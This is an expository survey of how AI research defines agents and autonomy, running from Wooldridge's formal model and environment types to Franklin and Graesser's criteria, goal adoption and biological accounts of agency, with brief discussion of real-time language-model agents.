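# Autonomous agents: how they are defined, how they are built to act in changing environments, and whether language-model agents fit

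## What is an agent, and when is its environment dynamic?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a computer system situated in an environment where it can act autonomously to meet its design objectives. This definition builds on Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), *Intelligent agents*, and roughly follows the wording of Wooldridge's later textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents*. It covers household thermostats, background programs that watch a mailbox, nuclear reactor controllers, and space probes too far from Earth for a ground crew to make every decision. Researchers have never settled on one definition of the word. According to Wooldridge, they agree on little beyond a broad consensus that autonomy is central.

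"Situated" means that the system receives input from its environment through sensors and can act to change that environment. The environment is everything outside the agent that it can sense or affect, and it may be physical or made of software. A thermostat's environment is a room. The environment of xbiff, an old Unix utility that displays an icon when mail arrives, is the computer it runs on. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) contrasts such systems with MYCIN, an early program that gave doctors advice on blood infections. MYCIN had no sensors and did not act on patients, because a user typed in the facts and read the answer.

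"Autonomous", in the basic sense, means that the agent acts without direct intervention by people or other systems, and controls both its internal state and its behaviour. Some authors require more, such as learning from experience. The "design objectives" are whatever the agent's builders made it to achieve. *Intelligent Agents*, a set of course slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), uses the term "delegated objectives" instead, which better suits an agent that gets its goals from a user after it is built. The thermostat's delegated objective is to maintain the room's temperature.

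An agent rarely has complete control over its environment. Each action available to it has preconditions (in one of Wooldridge's examples, an agent can lift a table only if the table is light enough), and an action can fail even when its preconditions are met. The agent's basic problem is to choose the action that best serves its objectives.

### The formal model

Wooldridge puts this picture into mathematics with two sets and two functions. Let $S = \{s_1, s_2, \dots\}$ be the states the environment can be in, and $A = \{a_1, a_2, \dots\}$ the actions open to the agent. The agent is then a function

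$$action : S^* \to A$$

where $S^*$ is the set of sequences of states. The function takes the whole series of states that the agent has met so far and returns one action. The environment is a function too:

$$env : S \times A \to \wp(S)$$

Here $\wp(S)$ is the set of all subsets of $S$. Given the current state and the agent's action, $env$ returns the set of states that could come next. If that set always has exactly one member, the environment is deterministic.

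Running the two functions against each other produces a history:

$$s_0 \xrightarrow{a_0} s_1 \xrightarrow{a_1} s_2 \xrightarrow{a_2} s_3 \cdots$$

A sequence is a possible history if every action $a_u$ is the one that $action$ returns for $(s_0, \dots, s_u)$, and every state $s_u$ after the first belongs to $env(s_{u-1}, a_{u-1})$. The set of all possible histories is the agent's characteristic behaviour in that environment. We can use this set to define properties such as safety exactly. For example, "the reactor does not blow up" is an invariant of a reactor controller if it holds in all the controller's possible histories.

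The thermostat can be modelled with two states, *cold* and *ok*, and two actions, *on* and *off*. Its function returns *on* if the state is *cold* and *off* otherwise. This choice depends only on the present state, so a function $S \to A$ is enough, and Wooldridge calls agents of this kind purely reactive. For the room, $env(cold, on) = \{cold, ok\}$, because the heater may not warm it if someone has left the door open, and $env(ok, off) = \{ok, cold\}$, because an unheated room may or may not cool before the next reading. One possible history is *cold*, *on*, *cold*, *on*, *ok*, *off*, *cold*, in which the heater fails once because the door is open, then succeeds, and the room cools again.

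So far the agent has had direct access to states, but real agents have only percepts, meaning whatever their sensors deliver at one moment. A function $see : S \to P$ maps each state to a percept, and the agent now chooses actions based on percept sequences, $action : P^* \to A$. Different states may yield the same percept. Wooldridge's example adds a second fact to the thermostat's world, whether John Major is Prime Minister. The two facts give four possible states, but the thermostat has only two percepts, so it cannot distinguish states that differ only in whether Major is Prime Minister. That limitation is harmless, but the thermostat also cannot distinguish a cold room with the door open from one with the door shut, and heating the first wastes fuel.

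The last refinement is memory. Carrying around an ever longer list of percepts is an awkward way to describe a machine, so Wooldridge gives the agent a set $I$ of internal states and a function

$$next : I \times P \to I$$

that updates the internal state with each new percept, while $action : I \to A$ picks the action from the result. The agent senses, updates, acts, and begins again. An ordinary thermostat needs to hold only its latest reading, so $next(i, p) = p$. Suppose, though, that a designer wants the heater to ignore passing draughts and start only after two cold readings in a row. Now $I = \{0, 1, 2\}$ is a count of consecutive cold readings. A cold percept raises the count by one, up to 2, an *ok* percept resets it to 0, and the heater runs only at 2. No purely reactive function can do this, since the same cold reading leads to *off* the first time and *on* the second. A function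 of the whole percept sequence can do it easily. That holds generally: for every agent with internal state there is one defined on sequences that behaves identically, so internal state adds nothing to what agents can do in principle.

### Kinds of environment

How hard an agent is to build depends on its environment, which the definition does not specify. In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) classify environments by five distinctions.

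| Distinction | What it turns on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible or inaccessible | Whether the sensors give the agent the complete state | Poker is inaccessible: a player cannot see the other hands |
| Deterministic or nondeterministic | Whether the current state and the chosen actions fix the next state | Backgammon is nondeterministic: players roll dice |
| Episodic or nonepisodic | Whether each decision stands alone | Picking parts off a conveyor belt is episodic: one part has no bearing on the next |
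| Static or dynamic | Whether the environment can change while the agent deliberates | Taxi driving is dynamic: traffic keeps moving |
| Discrete or continuous | Whether there is a limited number of distinct percepts and actions | Chess is discrete: each turn offers a fixed number of moves |

Some of these answers depend on the agent as much as on the world. Russell and Norvig point out that poker is deterministic for a player who can keep track of the order of the cards in the deck, and nondeterministic for everyone else.

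### Static and dynamic environments

Wooldridge defines "dynamic" slightly differently from Russell and Norvig. For Wooldridge, an environment is dynamic if other processes operate on it, so that it changes in ways beyond the agent's control. For Russell and Norvig, an environment is dynamic "for that agent" if it can change while the agent is deliberating. They call an intermediate case semidynamic, where the environment stays the same as time passes but the agent's score changes, as in chess with a clock.

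The definitions conflict even in simple cases. In poker, the other players change the state of the game, and Wooldridge and colleagues list the presence of other agents as one reason an environment may be dynamic. Russell and Norvig classify poker as static because nothing happens during a player's turn. A thermostat's room cools through an open door whatever the thermostat does, so it is dynamic if other processes acting on it are enough. But it is static by Russell and Norvig's test, because the thermostat decides in an instant and the room doesn't cool noticeably in that time.

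It seems best to use "dynamic" in Wooldridge's wide sense and to treat change during deliberation as the hard case, because it needs a different remedy. If the world changes only between decisions, an agent can cope by observing it again before each action. This does not help with changes that happen while the agent is deciding, so the agent must then decide faster or act before it has finished deliberating.

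The formal model handles only the easier kind. Its function $env$ can account for the open door because it returns a set of possible next states, but the state never changes while the agent is choosing an action. The simulator in Russell and Norvig's chapter has the same limit. It gives the agent a percept, gets an action and only then updates the world, so any other process the programmer includes, such as rain, can't change the world while the agent is deciding.

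Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, take up this gap for agents that learn by trial and reward. The standard mathematics there is the Markov decision process, a relative of Wooldridge's model with probabilities in place of sets of possible states and a reward at each step. In its usual form the environment pauses while the agent selects an action. Engineers who apply it to real-time problems either pause the simulation or make sure that selection takes negligible time. Ramstedt and Pal instead give the agent exactly one time step to choose, and let the world move during that step:

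$$\kappa(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; \pi(a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The left side is the probability of the next state and action together. On the right, $p$ moves the world from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ under the action $a_t$, which the agent chose one step earlier. Meanwhile the agent's policy $\pi$, its rule for picking actions, selects $a_{t+1}$ from what the agent knows at time $t$. By the time that choice takes effect, the world is already in $s_{t+1}$. The environment's state is therefore no longer enough to predict what happens next, because the agent has already chosen an action that has yet to take effect. The paper solves this by counting the pending action as part of the state. It proves that taking turns in this enlarged environment gives the same process as acting in real time in the original one, so the older theory still applies. However, Soft Actor-Critic,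 an established learning algorithm, performed worse in the real-time versions of several simulated tasks than in the turn-based ones.

Using one fixed step per decision suits a controller whose computing time hardly varies, but it suits language models badly. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, where its outputs trigger actions and the results become new input. Before it acts, the model may write a few tokens of reasoning or many thousands, so its computing time can vary widely.

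Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) observe in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* that most research on these agents has assumed that the environment changes only when the agent acts. They built three games in which the environment also changes while the agent reasons. One has hazards (cars on a road), another has opportunities that expire (food that appears and vanishes), and the third has a partner who moves independently in a shared kitchen. The state advances at a fixed rate, and an agent that is still reasoning when a step ends gets a default action, such as continuing in the same direction. To keep the results independent of hardware, they measure time in tokens, and each step lasts between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens.

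*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) presents the same contrast as two short algorithms. The synchronous loop waits for the model to finish before updating the world. The real-time loop waits for a set interval, then updates the world with the model's action if it is ready or a null action if it is not. With a long enough interval, the real-time loop becomes the synchronous one. This gives Russell and Norvig's phrase "for that agent" a precise meaning, because whether an environment is dynamic depends on how fast it changes relative to how long the agent takes to choose an action.

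Schneider and colleagues treat coding and most computer use as naturally static. That is fair when one agent has a folder of code to itself. If other people or agents are editing the same files, the environment is dynamic, and an agent working from a copy it read an hour ago may be fixing a function that no longer exists.

### Reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability

A system can satisfy the bare definition and be no cleverer than a thermostat. Wooldridge reserves the term "intelligent agent" for systems whose autonomous action is flexible, and by flexible he means that they have three abilities. Reactivity is the ability to perceive the environment and respond to changes in time for the response to be useful. Pro-activeness is taking the initiative to reach a goal, beyond answering events. Social ability is interacting with other agents, possibly human ones, to meet one's objectives.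 Computers exchange data all day long, and Wooldridge does not count that as social ability in any interesting sense. Other agents have aims of their own, so getting their help can take negotiation, or money. (Jennings and colleagues build flexibility into the definition itself, and so do not count thermostats as agents at all.)

Pro-activeness on its own is easy to program. Any ordinary procedure is pro-active in a sense, because the programmer specifies what must be true at the start and what will be true at the end, and the end state is the goal. This works as long as the starting assumptions stay true while the procedure runs and somebody still wants the result when it finishes. Both conditions usually hold for a compiler, but either can fail for a taxi driving to the airport, since the road may close or the passenger's flight may be cancelled. Reactivity on its own is also easy to program,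 with a handful of stimulus-response rules.

Combining them is the hard part. The taxi should follow its route without reconsidering it at every brake light, or it will never arrive, but it should change the route if the road closes and abandon the trip if the flight is cancelled. No simple rule identifies which events matter, and checking uses up time, which matters in a dynamic environment. Wooldridge compares the two kinds of failure to a manager who stays with a project long after it has lost its point and one who keeps switching projects without finishing any. He called the problem "essentially still open".

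### Agent architectures

The function $action$ specifies what an agent does and leaves out how it works that out. An agent architecture fills this in. For Wooldridge it is a map of the agent's internals: the data structures, the operations on them, and the flow of control between them. (Russell and Norvig use the word differently, for the computing device on which the agent's program runs.)

In principle, a designer could store the right action for every percept sequence in a table. Russell and Norvig estimate that for chess alone the table would need about $35^{100}$ entries, so a real agent has to compute its choices, which takes time. Wooldridge's model ignores this time and treats two agents that always choose the same actions as behaviourally equivalent, even if one needs a millisecond and the other an hour. That is reasonable in a static environment, where the slower agent arrives at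 the same result. In a dynamic environment, the world may have changed by the time the slower agent acts, so two agents that the model treats as equivalent can have quite different histories.

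## What separates an agent from an ordinary program?

Much software that nobody would normally call an agent can be described as a function from percepts to actions. Russell and Norvig's definition is just as broad, since it counts anything that "can be viewed as" sensing its environment and acting on it. Franklin and Graesser (1996) point out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that this makes every program an agent if its environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, reading input counts as sensing, and producing output counts as acting.

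Russell and Norvig count even the square-root function on a calculator as an agent, whose percepts are keystrokes and whose action is to display a number. They also count a clock, which perceives nothing. They treat the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", so they don't mind if it also applies to things that nobody needs to analyse that way. Franklin and Graesser accept that real-world categories have fuzzy edges, but they still wanted to distinguish agents from ordinary programs, because people who said they worked on agents were often told that agents sounded just like computer programs.

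Their recurring test case is a payroll program, which reads the pay records, produces the cheques and stops. A useful definition of an agent should exclude this program on principled grounds.

### Four narrower definitions

Maes (1995), in *Artificial life meets entertainment*, adds that an autonomous agent must achieve goals or tasks that its designers gave it, and must do so in a complex, dynamic environment. The calculator fails because its environment is only a keypad. Franklin and Graesser are not sure that the payroll program fails, understandably, since a company where people join, leave and change grade is complex and dynamic enough. The problem with the payroll program seems to be that it interacts so little with its environment, whereas Maes's condition covers only what the environment is like.

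*Architecture for Adaptive Intelligent Systems* (Hayes-Roth, 1993) also requires reasoning. An intelligent agent must continuously perceive changing conditions, act to affect them, and reason about what it perceives and what to do. The payroll program doesn't qualify because it does nothing between pay days. Hayes-Roth's own system, an experimental monitor for intensive-care patients called Guardian, does operate continuously. When it detects a problem, it keeps monitoring the patient while it makes a diagnosis. It is unclear whether a thermostat qualifies. A strict reading of the reasoning condition would exclude it, but Hayes-Roth lets perception drive action directly in some cases and means her definition to cover agents with very limited, stereotyped behaviour.

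IBM's *Intelligent Agent Resource Manager*, a 1996 technical paper, adds the requirement that an intelligent agent work on behalf of a user or another program. The agent must have some autonomy and use some representation of what the user wants. This definition excludes a bacterium, which doesn't act on anyone's behalf. Franklin and Graesser, quoting another IBM paper with nearly the same wording, ask whether it also excludes a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of the month. It is hard to say that it does, because a payroll program that starts by the calendar and contains the company's pay rules has much in common with IBM's own example, a news-reading agent. In that agent, a timer signals that it is half past the hour, and a rule responds by fetching new articles. Another rule files any article about Java security where the user will find it. IBM does require a minimum of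 intelligence and autonomy, but it draws that minimum as a line on a diagram, which doesn't settle whether the payroll program qualifies.

In a 1991 technical report quoted by Franklin and Graesser, Brustoloni requires agents to act purposefully "in the real world" and respond to outside events in time. This definition excludes the payroll program, but only because it excludes all software, including the mail watcher xbiff and IBM's news reader. It does include a thermostat. Brustoloni's simplest class, "regulation agents", react to each input as it arrives and neither plan nor learn. Franklin and Graesser guess that the name comes from temperature control.

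They suspect that each author based a definition on the examples they had in mind, which would explain why the four definitions exclude such different things. Only Hayes-Roth's definition, with the word "continuously", requires something that the payroll program lacks.

### A definition with five conditions

Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is situated in an environment and is part of it, senses and acts on that environment over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts so as to affect what it will sense later.

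Under the environment condition, whether a system is an agent depends on where it is. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a place without light. The environment can be very small. *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* (Franklin, 1997) describes a thermostat's environment with a single variable, the temperature.

An agent must sense and act on its own, without anyone else having to feed it input or interpret and use its output. Franklin compares a payroll program to a hammer. The hammer changes the nail, but the carpenter acts. Likewise, the user acts when a payroll program produces cheques. A thermostat, by contrast, acts by itself. This distinction matches intuition, but it is of limited use on its own because Franklin also holds that only autonomous agents produce actions. We would already need to know that the thermostat is an agent to say that it acts.

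"Over time" means the system keeps running. The payroll program, in Franklin and Graesser's words, "runs once and then goes into a coma" until someone calls it again.

The requirement that an agent pursue its own agenda is probably the weakest condition, though it sounds like the most demanding. Franklin traces every agenda to drives, which come from a designer or from evolution. In a complex agent, the drives branch into goals and subgoals. A thermostat has one drive, to keep the temperature within a range, and that drive is just a causal mechanism in the device. Franklin and Graesser also imagine an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells it. They conclude that it is pursuing its own agenda, though they consider it a borderline case and call it useless. If obeying George is an agenda, then a payroll program could have the agenda of getting the staff paid.

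So most of the work falls to the last condition, feedback. We can write part of it in the notation of Wooldridge's model, where $env(s, a)$ is the set of states that may follow action $a$ in state $s$, and $see$ turns a state into a percept. There must be some state $s$ and two actions $a$ and $b$ such that

$$\{see(s') : s' \in env(s, a)\} \neq \{see(s') : s' \in env(s, b)\}$$

In words, what the system does now affects what it may sense next, though an effect several steps later would also count. A thermostat in a cold room meets this condition. If the heater is on, the next reading may be *cold* or *ok*; if the heater is off and nothing else warms the room, it will be *cold*. The payroll program normally fails the condition because next month's records will be the same whatever it prints this month. The formula leaves out the words "so as to", which require the effect on later percepts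 to serve the agenda. The thermostat trivially meets this requirement, since its agenda is to keep later readings within a range.

| Case | Agent? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | No | Its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and it stops between runs |
| Spell checker called on demand | Typically no | It stops after each check |
| Spell checker that corrects as you type | Probably yes | It keeps running, and it reads text that it has changed |
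| Thermostat | Yes | It keeps running, and its heating changes its next reading |
| Bacterium | Yes | It keeps running, and its movements change what it senses; its drives come from evolution |

Franklin and Graesser reject the on-demand spell checker for the same reasons as the payroll program, but lack of feedback is a doubtful reason here. If the checker replaces misspelled words itself, its corrections will be part of its input the next time someone runs it on the same text. The rejection therefore has to depend on the time condition.

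The two spell checkers may use identical code to find mistakes. If the word processor calls the on-demand checker after every keystroke, the result behaves just like the checker that corrects as you type, so both should be classified the same way, even though the checking routine hasn't changed. The agent is therefore best understood as the routine together with the loop that calls it. This fits Franklin and Graesser's remark that an agent's subroutines need not be agents. Some subroutines do qualify, as in Sumpy, a program that tidies a Unix file system. Its components move between directories, compress files, back them up and put the program to sleep when the machine is busy. Each component runs continuously and affects what it senses next, so Franklin and Graesser count Sumpy both as one agent and as several.

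### Does the thermostat discredit the definition?

Franklin and Graesser raise the thermostat example themselves, and reply that anyone who commits to a definition risks strange results at the extremes. They also admit that the class they have defined is too large to be useful as it stands, and suggest narrowing it by borrowing a method from topology. Topologists define spaces in general, then add properties to pick out the kinds worth proving theorems about. A researcher can likewise add learning, mobility or communication to the basic definition and speak of "mobile, learning agents".

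Others define agents more strictly. Jennings and colleagues exclude thermostats because they lack flexibility. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) requires deliberation with an internal model, and treats a thermostat as "agent-like" only in a broad, metaphorical sense. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that an agent must have five elements: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and a capacity to weigh what matters in the present situation, given the system's commitments and the people it serves. A thermostat seems to fail the last requirement because it has one target and nothing to weigh it against.

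In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde object that most definitions are too loose to support a research programme. They propose that an agent must define its own individuality, be the active source of its activity in the environment, and regulate that activity by norms. They find that even minimal proto-cellular systems can qualify. These conditions probably separate the bacterium from the thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser group together. A bacterium maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings, while a thermostat's boundary is decided by its manufacturer and its temperature is set by its owner. But the same reasoning could exclude nearly every artificial agent built so far, because engineers usually decide what belongs to the system and what counts as success, and that is a serious drawback in a definition meant to be useful in computing.

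It seems to me a mistake to hold the thermostat against Franklin and Graesser.

The definition was meant to separate agents from ordinary programs, and a thermostat does differ from a payroll program because it keeps running and responds to the results of its own actions. A thermostat lacks the complexity and range people expect of an agent, but the definition was never meant to measure those. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists the definition among seven key ones and measures complexity and range separately, by grading systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A thermostat needs no step-by-step direction, but it has one simple goal and one job, so it would score very low on goal complexity and generality.

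Xbiff is a harder case. Its icon affects the mailbox only by prompting the user to read the mail. If an effect that passes through a person counts as feedback, then the payroll program has feedback too, because an underpaid employee can complain and a clerk can enter a correction that the program reads next month. If such effects don't count, the definition excludes a standard example of a software agent. A defender could appeal to the words "so as to" in the definition, since xbiff is meant to get the mail read, while nobody runs a payroll program to receive corrections. That reply works, but it makes whether a program is an agent depend on what its builders intended, which we can't determine from the program's behaviour.

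In the panel discussion after the paper's presentation, Charles Petrie pressed for an operational version of the definition. Franklin and Graesser respond in the published text with a list of what to describe: the system's environment, sensing capabilities, actions, drives and mechanism for selecting actions. The list is useful for describing something we already accept as an agent, but less useful as a test, because most of it also applies to the calculator: a keypad, keystrokes, a display, and Newton's method for choosing which number to show.

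### Objects and expert systems

Programmers had a more specific version of the complaint that agents are just programs: that they are just objects. In object-oriented programming, software consists of objects, each of which holds data and offers methods, which are operations that other objects can call. Wooldridge grants that an object controls its own state, since a programmer can make its data private. But it doesn't control its behaviour, because any other object can call its public methods at any time, and they run.

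Suppose a calendar object has a public method for booking a meeting. When another object calls the method, the meeting is booked. A calendar agent would instead receive a request, which it might turn down because its owner keeps Friday afternoons free. The agent decides whether to act, whereas with an object the caller decides. Wooldridge quotes a slogan for this: "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." The difference matters little when one team designs the whole system, because its objects can share a common goal. It matters much more when the agents belong to different organisations, and an action that suits one may harm another.

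Wooldridge accepts that a programmer can write the refusal into the booking method, and that people can build agents out of objects. He claims only that the basic object model does not include refusal and does not address how to combine reactive, pro-active and social behaviour. He adds that each agent has its own thread of control, meaning that it runs without waiting for a call, while a standard object system has a single thread for everything. This is close to the "over time" condition, since an ordinary object is inactive between calls, like a payroll program between pay days. "Active objects" do have their own thread, and Wooldridge considers them essentially agents, though not necessarily flexible ones.

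The ability to refuse is still an extra condition that doesn't follow from feedback. The agent that always obeys George runs continuously and affects what it senses, but in practice George decides what it does. By Wooldridge's contrast between agents and objects, it looks much like an object with one caller.

Expert systems are a disputed case because they may lack direct access to the world. MYCIN, a medical adviser, reached patients only through its user. Wooldridge therefore calls it "disembodied", and Franklin considers an expert system an instrument with which its user acts. Yet Russell and Norvig include a medical diagnosis system in their table of agents. Its percepts are symptoms, findings and the patient's answers, its actions are questions, tests and treatments, and its environment is the patient and the hospital.

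Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of environment. If the environment is the patient's body, a program like MYCIN can't sense or act on it without a person in between. If it is the person at the keyboard, a program that chooses its next question affects the next answer it receives, so it satisfies the feedback condition for as long as the consultation lasts. Russell and Norvig explicitly accept environments made of keyboard input and screen output. They care about how complex the relationship is between the agent's behaviour, its percepts and its goals.

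Neither description depends on how much medicine the program knows. Guardian also diagnoses patients, but it receives readings such as pulse and blood pressure from its environment several times a second, so nobody has to type them in. Wooldridge also acknowledges that some expert systems, particularly those that control equipment in real time, "look very much like agents", and gives ARCHON as an example.

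## What makes an agent autonomous, and whose objectives does it pursue?

Nearly every definition of an agent mentions autonomy, but researchers mean different things by it. *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2007) describes how roboticists came to use the word for performing tasks independently, while philosophers use it for the capacity to choose one's own goals. Both senses appear in research on software agents, along with at least two more. To see how they differ, suppose a company sends a wheeled robot along the pavements each morning to deliver parcels.

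### Four senses of autonomy

In the least demanding sense, which comes from Wooldridge and Jennings, an agent is autonomous if it acts without direct intervention. The robot qualifies if it steers itself from the depot to the customer's door, but not if an employee steers it by remote control. Slides by Wooldridge and colleagues describe a spectrum of autonomy from simple machines to people, and add that an agent can hand a decision to a higher authority when this is beneficial. The robot does this if it stops at a flooded underpass and calls the depot. Knowing when to call is hard. Jennings and Wooldridge point out in *Applications of Intelligent Agents* that an agent that keeps asking for guidance distracts its user needlessly, while one that never asks exceeds its authority.

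Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than what its designer built in, determines its behaviour. In their example, a clockmaker knows that a clock's owner will travel to Australia on a certain date and builds in a mechanism to reset the hands that day. The clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would belong to its maker. Similarly, a robot that follows a stored map and a fixed timetable may work for months without help and still have little autonomy in this sense. It would have more if it learned that a certain gate is locked after six and took a longer route in the evening. A robot can also learn a great deal while an employee watches and corrects its every move, so neither working without help nor learning from experience implies the other.

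A third sense concerns whether an agent can refuse other agents' goals. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argues that autonomy is relational, meaning that an agent is autonomous *from* something or someone. In a later paper, *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone make it relative to a goal and a resource as well. The robot might be autonomous from its customers but not from the depot, and autonomous in finding a route but not in getting through a closed gate. Castelfranchi also separates executive autonomy, which concerns how to achieve a given goal, from motivational autonomy, which requires having goals of one's own.

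An agent with motivational autonomy can still work for others, as long as it controls which of their goals it takes on. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, writes the adoption of a goal roughly like this:

$$\text{Goal-adopt}(x, y, p) = \text{R-Goal}\big(x,\; p,\; \text{Bel}(x, \text{Goal}(y, p))\big)$$

Agent $x$ adopts the goal $p$ from agent $y$ if $x$ has that goal because, and only as long as, $x$ believes $y$ has it. Suppose a customer who is out asks the robot to leave a parcel with a neighbour. A robot that adopts this goal will give it up if it learns that the customer has come home early and wants to receive the parcel in person.

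The agent also needs a motive for adopting another agent's goal. It may be altruistic, share a goal with the other agent, or expect something in return, like Adam Smith's butcher, who sells meat out of self-interest. Castelfranchi's 1995 paper treats self-interested adoption as one of the guarantees of an agent's control over its goals. A robot that agrees to carry a stranger's bag in exchange for having a gate opened has some of this control, while one that turns back whenever a passer-by orders it to has none, however well it drives. The agent needs control over its beliefs too, and Castelfranchi notes that promises and threats can't change those. For example, a passer-by can't make the robot believe that a street is closed by offering it a reward.

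### Goals from motivations

This leaves the question of where an agent's own goals come from. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, answer it with a hierarchy of three kinds of thing, which they specify in a formal language called Z. Simplified, it looks like this:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{object} &= \text{actions} + \text{attributes} \\
\text{agent} &= \text{object} + \text{goals} \\
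\text{autonomous agent} &= \text{agent} + \text{motivations}
\end{aligned}$$

An agent must have at least one goal, and an autonomous agent must also have at least one motivation. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment. A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead to goals but doesn't itself describe such a state. For example, greed is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank.

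In this hierarchy, an object only has to serve someone's goal to be an agent. A coffee cup sitting unused on a table is an object. When someone fills it with coffee, it serves that person's goal and becomes their agent, and it may later go back to being an object. A delivery robot with a dead battery would also be an agent if somebody used it as a doorstop. Because an agent doesn't have to sense anything, Luck and d'Inverno count many things as agents that Wooldridge would not.

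The cup is not autonomous, because it gets its goal from a person. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so Luck and d'Inverno conclude that some agents must generate their own goals. They describe a robot on a car production line with three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). When its power runs low, the robot may replace its goal of fitting tyres with that of recharging. If it is about to overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing. They call this robot autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them. By the same reasoning, a delivery robot that interrupts its deliveries to recharge is also autonomous.

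This seems too easy, because an engineer can write a rule that sends the robot to a charger when its battery falls below 15 per cent, and calling the rule "hunger" adds nothing to it. The motivation of achievement is more doubtful still, because fitting tyres is the factory's own objective, moved up a level from goal to motivation. A robot that sets its own goals can cope with more situations than one that waits for instructions, so the hierarchy marks a real difference in design. But Luck and d'Inverno's chain of goals ends inside the robot only because they don't ask who put the motivations there.

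In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe treat autonomy as all or nothing, because a system either can generate its own goals or can't. They contrast it with independence, which comes in degrees. In one scheme they discuss, an agent that makes a decision alone has complete autonomy, and an agent that shares the decision has less autonomy as more agents take part. They accept independence as a practical approximation to autonomy but deny that the two are the same. If a robot generates its own goal and then needs a passer-by to open a gate, it depends on the passer-by but is still autonomous.

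### Norms that a system generates itself

Barandiaran and colleagues ask where an agent's norms come from. They set three conditions for agency: individuality, being the active source of activity, and norms. The individuality condition excludes anything whose boundary depends on an observer. A gas has no boundary except its container. A robot holds together better, but people treat it as one thing because of how they assembled it and because the whole is useful to them. If every individual needed an observer to draw its boundary, each observer would need another observer, without end. A living cell doesn't need an observer to draw its boundary because it produces its own membrane.

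The condition about being the active source, which they call interactional asymmetry, is harder to pin down. Energy is a poor test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. Statistical measures of influence don't settle the matter either. Someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in nearly the same way after the first moment, yet only the diver is acting. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at whether the system changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment:

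$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S, E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S, E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for $S$ and $E$ are symmetrical because each state influences the other. The equation for $p$ is asymmetrical because, during some period $T$, the system's own state changes one of the conditions. The diver's muscles do this when they move the diver from solid ground at the cliff's edge into free fall. A delivery robot arguably does the same when it drives off a kerb.

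Norms distinguish an action from a tremor. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremor, but the movement isn't governed by any norm of theirs. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth satisfies the kitten's own norm of staying alive, but the mother does the acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions for agency. It has to keep rebuilding itself to exist, so it can succeed or fail at finding food, whatever any observer thinks.

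A delivery robot is different even if it looks after its battery. When the battery runs out, the robot stops, but someone can plug it in a month later and send it out again, whereas a bacterium that goes without food for long enough falls apart. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms from outside, for example by optimising a function that someone else has fixed. They don't require agents to be alive, however, because self-sustaining habits or patterns of brain activity could in principle generate norms too. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still grounds agency in self-maintaining organisation and traces it from protocells to human beings.

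### Can a system with designed objectives be a full agent?

Applied to artificial agents, the biological account yields this argument:

1. A full agent regulates its behaviour by norms that its own organisation generates.
2. An objective set by a designer is not a norm that the system's own organisation generates.
3. A system built to meet design objectives regulates its behaviour only by objectives that its designer set.
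4. Therefore, such a system is not a full agent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. One reply is that living things don't choose their drives either. Evolution gave the bacterium its attraction to food, much as an engineer gave the robot its delivery task. In his 2011 classification of goals, Castelfranchi groups evolved and engineered goals together as "inborn/given", and Franklin says an agent's "own agenda" can come from either source. If an outside origin disqualifies the robot, it also disqualifies the bacterium and people, since nobody chose to feel hunger.

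This reply works against anyone who thinks that agents must originate their own goals. It also supports Luck and d'Inverno, because engineered motivations would then be no worse than evolved ones. It is weaker against Barandiaran and colleagues, who ask what sustains a norm now. The bacterium needs food because of its present organisation, however that organisation arose. They also accept norms that come partly from outside, such as social norms, provided that the individual internalises them and is affected in some way by success or failure. But being late doesn't affect the delivery robot's condition, and it matters only to the company and its customers.

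The main question, then, is whether self-maintenance matters to agency. People sometimes give up their lives for a cause, and they are surely acting when they do, which is one reason to doubt that it matters. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that a person also maintains habits and a coherent way of behaving, and that these can have norms of their own. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to apply, because it is much less clear when a habit has failed to maintain itself than when a bacterium has.

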